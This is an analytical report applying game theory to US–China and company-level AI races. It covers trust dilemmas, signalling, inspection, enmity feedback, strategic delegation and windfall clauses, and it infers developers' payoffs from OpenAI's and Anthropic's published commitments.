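Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race carries risks beyond those of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, quotes this conclusion and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

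The belief threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose China prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the United States will too, and it is currently 60 percent sure. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements are weak evidence of what the United States will do, because politicians have domestic reasons to make them. But even weak evidence could lower China's confidence from 60 percent to below 50. If China then raced, Americans who had described it as racing would appear to have been right, even though China had preferred mutual restraint.

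An account of a race can also mislead by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the possibility that neither would.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* offers three pieces of evidence that the United States and China aren't yet racing to superintelligence. China has not talked or acted as if it were trying to get there first, at least in public. The United States has loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race.

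This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. A state planning a secret programme would also avoid talking about it, and a state without enough advanced chips might move slowly whatever it wanted. Chip sales to China may reflect the seller's commercial interests more than the strategic aims of the United States. Some evidence also points the other way. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this announcement to argue that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A cautious American official would find Alibaba's plan hard to ignore, even though it isn't a decision by the Chinese government.

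People who spread the race story may have their own reasons for doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compares them with earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. The missile gap fits this pattern, since the inflated estimate came from the service that would operate the American missiles. Such interests are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false.

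### When suspicion is rational

Supporters of racing can argue, without proving that China wants to win, that nobody knows and that misplaced trust would do far more harm than misplaced suspicion. If losing the race means permanent subjection, a is very large, and even a modest chance that China prefers to win may justify racing. Jervis offers them another argument. Even a state that is peaceful today can't bind its future leaders, who may have different values. Judging a rival's present intentions correctly is therefore not enough for a lasting agreement.

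The argument has force, but it applies equally to China. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to suspect that the United States wanted to win. Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower capability growth might then have looked like either a change of heart or a trick. Two states that both prefer restraint will race if each thinks it is safest to assume the worst about the other's intentions.

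The argument also assumes that a developer loses little by wrongly suspecting its rival. In the trust dilemma above, a developer that races against a restrained rival still gets 2. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a state can influence whether its opponent races. If the rival sees the race begin and joins in, the developer gets only 1 from racing, whatever the rival originally wanted. Restraint is worth 3q, where q is now the chance that the rival will hold back if the developer does. Restraint is then better when q is above one third, instead of one half. The threshold falls because racing now provokes a rival that would otherwise have held back.

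If *a* is very large, it can still outweigh this effect. If holding back alone paid −8, the threshold would be 82 percent even with a rival that responds. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on the claim that a state can't recover once it falls behind. Jervis observes that a state that can bear being exploited can wait to see what its rival does before deciding. A state that could catch up through its own research or espionage would have less need to guess its rival's intentions in advance.

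### Signals that could separate the two kinds of rival

Much of this problem would disappear if a developer that prefers restraint could prove that preference. To prove it, the developer would need to do something that a developer determined to win would refuse to do.

A signal of restraint isn't necessarily convincing just because sending it lowers the developer's own payoff. Suppose the signal persuades the rival to hold back when it would otherwise have raced. A developer that prefers restraint then gets 3 instead of 1, so it would give up as much as 2 to send the signal. A developer with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs described at the start gets 4 instead of 1 by racing against the restrained rival, so it would give up as much as 3 to deceive it. If the signal lowers both developers' payoffs by the same amount, any loss large enough to deter the deceptive developer would also deter the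 honest one.

The signal has to lower the payoff of a developer that wants to win more than that of one that prefers restraint. With these payoffs, the reduction must be more than 3 for the first and less than 2 for the second. A temporary pause by a leader might meet this condition, because a developer that wants to win would put more value on the lead it gave up. Kydd similarly concludes that a convincing arms concession must have enough military value that an aggressive state would not make it, but not so much that it would leave a peaceful state exposed.

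Kydd also finds that weak states, and states that arms races and war would hurt most, are the most likely to refrain from building arms to show peaceful intentions. A leading developer that feels secure may therefore be slower to send such a signal. But in AI, observers may struggle to tell whether a lagging developer is holding back by choice or lacks the chips to go faster.

Signals are also easier to read when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, which Jervis identifies as one of the main conditions for cooperation. In AI development, the two are hard to tell apart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the view that safety researchers need the most capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If that view is right, a state building such systems to make them safe will look much like one building them to win.

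Inspection is the main alternative to reading signals, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this research, think superintelligence would be an easier case than AI in general. A project would need enormous data centres that other states could see, and a state could protect its secrets by keeping the centres that train such systems separate from those that run its military AI. The two acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

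Inspection can work without revealing a rival's values. If a developer that wants to win knows that others would catch it early, its payoff from racing alone might fall from 4 to 2. It would then prefer restraint as long as its rival held back, and the rival would no longer need to know the developer's original preferences. Inspection also helps with Jervis's worry about future leaders, since a successor with different values would face the same inspectors. The successor could expel them, but doing so would warn others.

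## When the race changes what developers want

Mistaken beliefs can make two developers race even if their payoffs never change. But a race can also change the payoffs, which makes them endogenous, so a modeller can't fix them at the start. This can happen in at least four ways. Corner-cutting can create hostility, which leads to more corner-cutting. A board can put someone in charge whose values differ from its own. Competition can enrich companies with some values and ruin companies with others. Rivals can sign an agreement that changes what the loser gets.

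Hostility changes a developer's own values, whereas appointments and competition change whose values count. An agreement changes the consequences of each outcome without changing anyone's values. As in the trust dilemma, a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that payoffs have changed.

### Hostility that feeds on itself

Suppose that two developers know nothing about anyone's capability, and that μ is 0.7. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each then chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), which is 0.35/e, or total safety if enmity is 0.35 or less. Their model holds enmity constant. Now let the race run over several periods, and let this period's safety level affect the next period's enmity:

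next enmity = 0.3 + 0.7(1 − s).

Enmity falls to 0.3 if both developers are completely safe and rises to 1 if both drop all precautions. A developer that watches its rival endanger everyone may trust that rival less with power, and so see even a safe success by the rival as worse. The rule and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real developers.

| Period | Enmity from a start at 0.40 | Risk | Enmity from a start at 0.45 | Risk |
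|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 13% | 0.45 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 10% | 0.46 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 5% | 0.46 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.47 | 26% |
| Long run | 0.30 | 0% | 0.57 | 39% |

The starting points differ by only 0.05, but one leads to total safety and the other to a permanent race. When enmity is above 0.35, the two equations combine into

next enmity = 1 − 0.245/e.

Enmity stays the same if e² − e + 0.245 = 0, which has solutions at about 0.43 and 0.57. Just below 0.43, enmity falls each period until the developers reach total safety and it settles at 0.3. Between 0.43 and 0.57 it rises towards 0.57, and above 0.57 it falls back towards 0.57. This makes 0.43 a tipping point. Developers could stay there in theory, but the smallest disturbance would send enmity towards 0.3 or 0.57.

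The meaning of the risks depends on what a period represents. If the periods are stages of preparation for a single race, only the risk in the last one matters. If each period is a separate race with its own chance of disaster, starting at 0.40 carries a 25 percent chance of disaster before the developers reach total safety.

With a tipping point, a temporary measure can have a permanent effect. Developers stuck at an enmity of 0.57 have a safety level of 0.61. If an agreement made both keep safety at 0.82 for one period, enmity would fall below 0.43, and they would go on to total safety after the agreement lapsed. A weaker agreement that held safety at 0.75 would lower enmity only to 0.475, and enmity would then climb back.

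Small changes to the numbers in this example would change the result, though. Lowering the baseline from 0.3 to below about 0.29 would make every start eventually lead to total safety, while raising it above 0.35 would make every start lead to a race. Raising μ from 0.7 to 0.72 would also remove the permanent race. Feedback of this kind doesn't guarantee a tipping point, and whether one exists depends on numbers nobody knows.

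These developers also react only to the present. A developer that looked ahead would have a reason to be more careful, since its care would make its rival less hostile, and a less hostile rival takes more precautions, which is good for both.

### Appointing a less hostile leader

A player can sometimes do better by letting someone with different goals play on its behalf, which economists call strategic delegation. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 about the value of being committed to a way of making decisions.

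*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) gives the standard example. Two owners care only about profit. Each first decides how much to reward its manager for profit and how much for sales revenue. The managers then compete, each knowing how the other is paid. Suppose the market price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns a profit of 400.

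One owner can improve on this by rewarding sales as well. With the best such contract, its manager makes 30 units, the rival's manager cuts back to 15, and the owner earns 450. But the other owner can also reward sales, and when both do, each firm makes 24 units and earns only 288.

If the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, the advice reverses. When one firm raises its price, its rival does too, so each owner wants a manager who cares less about sales, and both owners earn more. Fershtman and Judd's general rule is that owners distort their managers' incentives in whichever direction makes the rival react in their favor, though they gain nothing if the rival doesn't react.

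Safety in the race model works like price. The following calculation, which isn't in either paper, shows why. Suppose that developer 1 is safer than developer 2 by d. With no information about capabilities, developer 1 wins with probability (μ − d)²/(2μ²). A small cut in its safety, ε, raises that probability by ε(μ − d)/μ², and each extra win is worth s₁ − (1 − e₁)s₂. The cut costs it ε times its chance of having won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost and rearranging gives its best safety level, up to the usual ceiling of 1:

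s₁ = (μ + (3 − 2e₁)s₂)/3.

At any enmity up to 1, developer 1 therefore wants more safety when developer 2 chooses more. More safety slows developer 2, so developer 1 wins more often and has more to lose from a faulty system. Unless developer 1's enmity is 1, losing is also less bad for it, because developer 2 is more likely to succeed safely if it wins. The less safe developer responds the same way when the two safety levels are close.

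A board choosing who runs developer 1 does better with a leader who is less hostile than itself. Suppose both leaders start with their boards' enmity, e. A slightly less hostile leader at developer 1 chooses slightly more safety. This has almost no direct effect on the board's payoff, because the old level was already the board's best response to the rival's. But the rival responds by choosing more safety too, and if its level rises by ε, the board gains about (1 − e/2)ε.

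The effect can be large. Suppose μ is 1 and neither board values the other's success (e = 1). The table shows the first board's expected payoff and the risk of disaster for two possible leaders on each side.

| | Rival's leader has an enmity of 1 | Rival's leader has an enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own leader has an enmity of 1 | 0.25 (risk 50%) | 0.41 (risk 28%) |
| Own leader has an enmity of 0.5 | 0.31 (risk 28%) | 0.50 (risk 0%) |

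A board does better with the milder leader, whichever leader its rival has. Against a hostile leader, the milder one wins only 40 percent of the time, but chooses a safety level of 0.78 and leads the rival to raise its own from 0.50 to 0.68. If both boards appoint the milder leader, the danger disappears, even though the boards themselves are as hostile as before.

If the boards can choose any leader, they could also reach an unequal outcome. One board appoints a leader with an enmity of about 0.28, who takes every precaution, and the other keeps a hostile leader. The first board then expects a payoff of 0.33 and the second 0.54, with a risk of 12 percent. Even the first board does better than the 0.25 it would get if both leaders were hostile.

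### If the rival can't see the appointment

These results depend on the rival knowing who is in charge and what that person wants. If the first board appoints the milder leader in secret, the rival still expects a hostile one and keeps its safety level at 0.5. The new leader chooses 0.67 and wins less often, and the board's payoff is 0.23 instead of 0.25.

Secrecy also undermines an arrangement that already works. If both sides expect mild leaders and total safety, a board can raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54 by secretly appointing a hostile leader. When boards can't see each other's appointments, each does best with a leader who shares its own values, and the risk returns to 50 percent.

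Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings, since firms rarely change their contracts. This argument is weaker for a race that happens only once. Rivals can see who the new chief executive is, but not the private instructions that came with the job. A board that can dismiss its leader just before the race ends has also made only a weak commitment. To benefit from commitment, the board would have to give up some of its power to interfere.

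Delegation can also help a laggard when capabilities are public. The leading developer's safety level is then its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the safety level is 0.5, and the laggard's board gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the board visibly appoints someone with an enmity of 0.3, the safety level rises to 1, which is total safety, and the board gets 0.4. An appointment may convince a rival when a statement would not, because it changes who makes the decisions.

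A mild leader is not always the best choice, however. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if there are four laboratories and enmity is below 0.89, rivals speed up when one shows a little restraint. By Fershtman and Judd's rule, a board in that race would gain from a leader who was slightly too keen to win.

### Which values survive competition

Competition can change an industry's values without anyone intending it. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that firms would behave as if they maximised profit, because those that didn't would go out of business. If they are right, there is no need to ask where developers' payoffs come from, because the surviving developers would be those that judged the value of winning correctly, whatever their founders believed.

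Economists test this argument with models in which preferences determine behaviour, while real gains and losses determine which preferences spread. In the imitation models described earlier, by contrast, developers copy strategies and keep the same payoffs. Alger and Weibull (2018) survey this research in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and conclude that selection favours pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If players know each other's preferences, selection undermines self-interest in virtually every game.

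Heifetz and colleagues prove a general version of the second claim. Slightly distorting what a player wants has almost no direct effect on its real payoff, because its behaviour was already close to the best available, but it has a much larger effect on how other players behave. In almost every game, some degree of almost any distortion therefore benefits the player, and selection will not eliminate it. The proof covers games with a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply to a simple choice between racing and holding back.

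In one of their examples, each player chooses a level of activity, x, and earns (α − b × the rival's level − x)x. If players can see each other's preferences, the population converges on players who overrate the return to their own activity by

b²α/(4 + 2b − b²).

With b = 0.5, the bias is about 5 percent of α. It disappears only if b is 0, when neither player affects the other. Some bias remains even if players observe each other's preferences with limited error, or can't observe them at all in some encounters.

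The theorem doesn't establish whether selection favours overvaluing victory or undervaluing it, but for the race without information about capabilities, we can work this out for a large population from the boards' payoffs in the earlier table. Suppose that many developers meet in pairs, can see each other's values, and spread in proportion to their chance of a safe win. A developer with an enmity of 0.5 then does better than one with an enmity of 1, whichever kind of rival they face (0.31 versus 0.25 with one kind, and 0.50 versus 0.41 with the other). Selection therefore favours the milder developers, even though only safe wins help a developer spread.

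Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reach a matching result for two-person games. When players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable, and in this race the efficient outcome is total safety. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs, which here means a 50 percent risk.

The efficient result is partly due to what Arthur Robson called the secret handshake. In a population where everyone races, a newcomer could race against ordinary rivals but hold back when it met another of its own kind. It would never do worse than the rest and would sometimes do better. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that some models rule out such preferences. Some also leave out players who take the same action whatever they believe about others, and including them can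 change which preferences are stable.

But AI developers don't form a large population. In a race between two, the developer with an enmity of 0.5 expects a payoff of 0.31 and its hostile rival expects 0.41. Being milder raises the first developer's payoff, but raises its rival's by more. If investors and engineers move to whichever company did better, hostility spreads. Boudreau and Shunda (2012), in *On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests*, find that in finite populations selection favours players who overvalue the prize and spend too much on winning it. In a small group, harming a rival improves a player's relative position nearly as much as helping itself does.

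Competition can also affect who enters the race. *On the evolution of attitudes towards risk in winner-take-all games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) examines a long-standing conjecture that only risk-takers survive contests such as patent races. *Rent, Risk and Replication. Preference Adaptation in Winner-take-all Markets* (Wärneryd, 1995) finds instead that cautious types may survive, but that people who like risk specialise in contests, and their combined efforts use up the whole value of the prize. A technology race could thus attract unusually bold people even if society remained cautious overall.

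Overconfidence works differently from a love of winning. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024) studies players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result. With two players, more overconfidence in either one makes both try less hard. With three or more, it can push their total effort above the value of the prize. Overconfidence also draws more players into the contest, and in most race models more competitors increase the danger.

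The main difficulty in applying all these models to AI is that selection only works if some companies survive. A disaster that ruins everyone can't favor careful companies over careless ones. Any selection has to happen earlier, in contests over products, funding and staff, where the penalty for cutting corners may be much smaller than in the final race. Those contests could select for haste even if haste would have been a disadvantage in the final race.

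### Agreeing to share the gains

Rivals can also change their payoffs by contract, as in the windfall clause described earlier, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Bova and colleagues give a formula for any pledged share of the prize (τ) and any donation enmity (d), which is how bad a donation is for a developer relative to disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 − τd to the winner and (1 − τ)e less than that to the loser, so the effective enmity is

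e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is 1, this equals e, so a clause that sends the money to causes the developers strongly dislike has no effect on safety. It therefore matters which causes are chosen and who chooses them. Bova and colleagues note that donation enmity would differ if every signatory had an equal say in the choice.

How much a pledge improves safety also depends on what the developers know. The next table applies the formula to two developers with e = 1, μ = 1 and d = 0.2.

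| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 10% | 57% | 45% |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0% | 41% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0% | 34% | 1% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With private information, where developers know only their own strength, even a 99 percent pledge leaves a risk of about one third, because any enmity above zero leaves at least that much when μ is 1. Bova and colleagues concentrate on public information, where safety responds smoothly to the pledge. They say their results are otherwise mostly the same, but the table shows that a partial pledge reduces risk much less with private information.

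Developers are also more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose they sign before anyone knows the capabilities, but expect public information during the race. With two developers and μ = 1, the highest donation enmity at which they would pledge everything rises from the earlier 0.56 at an enmity of 0.5 to 0.83 at an enmity of 1. With five developers and an enmity of 0.5, it is 0.80. In that case they would sign even if they liked the good causes less than their rivals, because their expected payoff without the clause is so low.

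Bova and colleagues compare this early clause with a late one, which developers negotiate after learning everyone's capabilities. Suppose that the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, enmity is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The smallest pledge that brings total safety is

τ = (1 − s)/(1 − sd),

where s is the level without the clause. Here that is 0.4/0.88, or about 45 percent. The leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91, and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.64. A late clause can thus be tailored to the race, and in this case the leader would accept one as long as d was no more than 0.625.

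They also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave an early clause once they knew their positions in the race. This is too optimistic because they average over all possible leads, while a leader that knows its own lead would decide based on that lead. If everyone has pledged the whole prize and d is 0.2, a leader gets 0.8 under the clause. At an enmity of 0.5, it would do better without the clause if its lead were above 0.4. This happens in 36 percent of races when μ is 1, and in 64 percent when μ is 2, the value Bova and colleagues use in their main example.

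In the model, a leader wants to withdraw only if it would be at least 80 percent safe anyway, and letting every such leader go would add only about one percentage point to the average risk. But the laggard would lose its share of the gains, and might refuse to sign if it expected the leader to leave.

### In defence of fixed payoffs

Economists have good reasons for treating preferences as fixed. Alger and Weibull point out that the assumption lets economists study each person or firm separately and reach clear conclusions about many questions. A modeller who could change what people want whenever a prediction failed could make the model fit any result.

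One defence of fixed payoffs against these examples is that a modeller can vary the parameter that sets them. Armstrong and colleagues give the risk for every level of enmity between 0 and 1, so if a race makes developers more hostile, a reader can look up the risk at the new level. This is enough when the change comes from outside the race, such as a war that sours relations between two states, or when the feedback between the race and enmity is weak.

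Suppose the next period's enmity in the earlier example were 0.4 + 0.2(1 − s). Starting enmities of 0.40 and 0.45 would then both lead to an enmity of about 0.44 and a risk of 21 percent. A modeller who ignored the feedback and tried every enmity from 0.40 to 0.45 would report a risk between 13 and 22 percent, a range that includes the correct 21 percent.

With the stronger feedback, the same modeller would report the same range, but the risk ends up at either zero or 39 percent, both outside that range. Each calculation is correct for the enmity assumed, but most of those levels of enmity wouldn't last. The modeller would also expect a cut in enmity from 0.45 to 0.42 to lower the risk by about five percentage points, when it would actually make the difference between a permanent race and no race. Trying a wider range of values would include both outcomes, but it wouldn't show that they were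 the only lasting ones, or that a temporary measure could move developers from one to the other.

The other reply is to model how payoffs form as part of a larger game whose own payoffs are fixed. Fershtman and Judd do this with managers, whose incentives follow from the owners' unchanging wish for profit. Bova and colleagues do it with the windfall clause, which changes the effective enmity while the underlying enmity stays fixed. This works well for appointments and agreements, because somebody chooses the new payoffs and has reasons for the choice. It also works for selection, provided the modeller can say what counts as success. The race between two developers showed that selection can favour opposite values depending on whether growth depends on relative or absolute success.

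Hostility is harder to model as a choice in a larger game. People don't usually decide to resent a rival out of self-interest, so the larger game still needs a rule for how conduct produces hostility, and that rule is a claim about psychology. The larger game can also have several equilibria, and a modeller who stops after finding one will miss the others, as would a modeller who treated hostility as fixed.

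Changing preferences raise a further problem, which von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, describes for economic policy in general. Economists usually judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if the outcome has shaped those preferences. In the feedback example, the choice of preferences happens not to matter, because developers prefer the safe outcome to the permanent race both before and after the race makes them more hostile. A developer with an enmity of 0.3 values the safe outcome at 0.85 and the permanent race at 0.52, and one whose enmity has risen to 0.57 values them at 0.71 and 0.44.

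## What is known about developers' actual payoffs

Some of the payoff numbers in a race model have to come from outside it, whether the modeller fixes the payoffs in advance or lets the race change them. The conduct of real developers is the natural source, but these numbers are hard to infer from it because developers with very different payoffs can act in exactly the same way.

### Different payoffs, same conduct

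In the contest modelled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two equally capable developers that know each other's strength each choose a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. Even an observer who could measure a safety level of 0.5 would learn only that decisiveness times enmity is 4, not the value of either one. The table shows several pairs of developers that would choose this level.

| Both developers | Own win | Rival's win | Disaster | e | m, as they see it | Safety level |
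|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cautious | 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Resent a rival's success | 100 | −60 | −100 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Have little fear of disaster | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Are in a decisive race | 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Wrongly think the race is decisive | 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.2 | 20 (really 5) | 0.5 |

Every pair except the cautious one runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. Better relations might help the pair that resent each other's success, and evidence about the danger might help the pair with little fear of disaster. The pair in a decisive race has the same values as the cautious pair, so changing its attitudes would not address the cause of its risk. The pair that is wrong about the race needs only a better estimate of it.

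Real observers can't even measure the safety level. They see budgets, published tests and release dates.

An observer learns more about a developer's payoffs by watching how its caution changes when only one circumstance changes, such as its lead or its rivals' caution. Such cases are rare, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each said in advance what they would do in certain circumstances, and these promises, if sincere, can reveal which outcomes each company prefers.

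### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In a clause directly relevant to enmity, the charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*).

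A short calculation, which is original to this report, shows how much enmity such a promise allows. Suppose that a developer wins with probability p if it keeps competing, and that the race then ends in disaster with probability r, whoever wins. If the developer steps aside, the rival wins with total safety. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, stepping aside is worth 1 − e and competing is worth (1 − r)(1 − (1 − p)e). The developer prefers to step aside when

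e < r/(1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)).

| Risk if both keep competing (r) | Highest enmity if its chance of winning is 20% | Highest enmity if its chance of winning is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Even a fairly hostile developer could sincerely make this promise if it thought the race was dangerous and that it would probably lose. The clause also left OpenAI to decide which projects were safety-conscious enough to help, and a company that thinks its own laboratory is the safest will rarely decide that another qualifies.

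In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI calls itself "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years earlier and promises to be open about changes to its principles. index.vn reports that the document doesn't mention OpenAI's earlier promise to step aside, and infers that OpenAI will put competitiveness first if it has to. The omission is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI could leave the promise out of a new document without withdrawing it.

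Even if OpenAI has abandoned the promise, its values may not have changed, because a developer with the same values can become less willing to step aside as its chance of winning grows. At a risk of 30 percent, for example, a developer with an enmity of 0.5 would step aside if its chance of winning were 20 percent but not if it were 50 percent.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of this commitment, under which Anthropic would temporarily pause its own training if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

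Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

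Promises that depend on competitors replaced the old commitment, and they remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
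| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The table includes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when race models predict the most pressure. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases and notes on its policy page that it has always been free to do so (Anthropic, 2026), but being free to pause does not commit it to pausing.

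Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety is little evidence of how much enmity it feels toward rivals. In the precipice model with public information, a leader would use its lead for safety even if it placed no value on a rival's success, because its own enmity doesn't affect its safety level. The promise is slight evidence that Anthropic doesn't care only about profit, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a larger lead never makes a profit-maximising firm more willing to pause.

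We can learn more from the promise to match careful competitors, if it is sincere. A developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would race even if its rivals held back, so a developer that intends to match their restraint must have something closer to trust dilemma payoffs. If we apply the thresholds of Roussel and colleagues to two evenly matched companies, an unconditional pledge implies an enmity below about 0.10, while a conditional pledge is consistent with any enmity up to about 0.39.

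Anthropic's enmity did not necessarily rise in February. The company may have had trust dilemma payoffs all along, but expected others to adopt similar pledges at first and then lost hope. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor before its matching promise applies. If there were five such competitors, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only 59 percent.

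People also disagree about what the old pledge meant. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy argues that the earlier text was clearly presented as unconditional and that the change was therefore massive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

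The new policy could have come from a greedy company that feared losing sales as easily as from a benevolent one that feared careless rivals. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. A pause would have cost the company far more by then than in 2023, when it first made the pledge.

### Cheap statements and costly acts

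Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and others backed Amodei's call for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

Endorsements like these are weak evidence of a developer's payoffs. In most race models a developer gains when its rivals slow down, so even a developer determined to win would endorse a slowdown. A company that backs a binding rule gives up more, but a rule that preserved the current order would suit the leader, and one that let others catch up would suit a laggard. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

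Statements are better evidence of beliefs. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Roussel and colleagues recount. Their companies' conduct is therefore hard to explain by supposing that the executives had never considered a catastrophe. They might still think the risk is only 1 percent, or that somebody else would take it anyway.

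OpenAI's decision to delay its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, looks more costly, but it is weak evidence of whether the company wants to win or prefers restraint. *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company ruled out an offering in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, which may give Anthropic more room for its own reported listing. A delayed share sale costs a developer that wants to win about as much as one that prefers restraint. It also doesn't stop OpenAI from training models as fast as before. By April the company had raised more than $122 billion privately in a year, according to DT Next.

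A voluntary pause in training would be better evidence, because the company would give up ground in the race itself. In Gan's model, a company concerned only with its business interests would pause for a month only if it expected this to lower the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If it paused for a smaller reduction of h points, it must regard catastrophe as a loss of at least 8.3/h times its stake in the business. That is about 8 times the stake if h is 1, and 83 times if h is 0.1.

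An outsider who doesn't know h can't tell intense fear of a small danger from moderate concern about a larger one. The calculation also fails if the laboratory paused for another reason, such as repairing its security, satisfying a regulator or limiting its legal liability. To learn about payoffs from a pause, an outsider would want to know what the laboratory expected the pause to achieve, whether rivals were pausing too, and what the laboratory would have done without outside pressure.

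### Who receives the prize

Contracts are better evidence of developers' payoffs than speeches because they determine who gets paid. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* describes how OpenAI's contracts with investors changed. Microsoft's early investment entitled it to a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, other investors supplied $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company with no cap on profits. OpenAI completed that change in October 2025.

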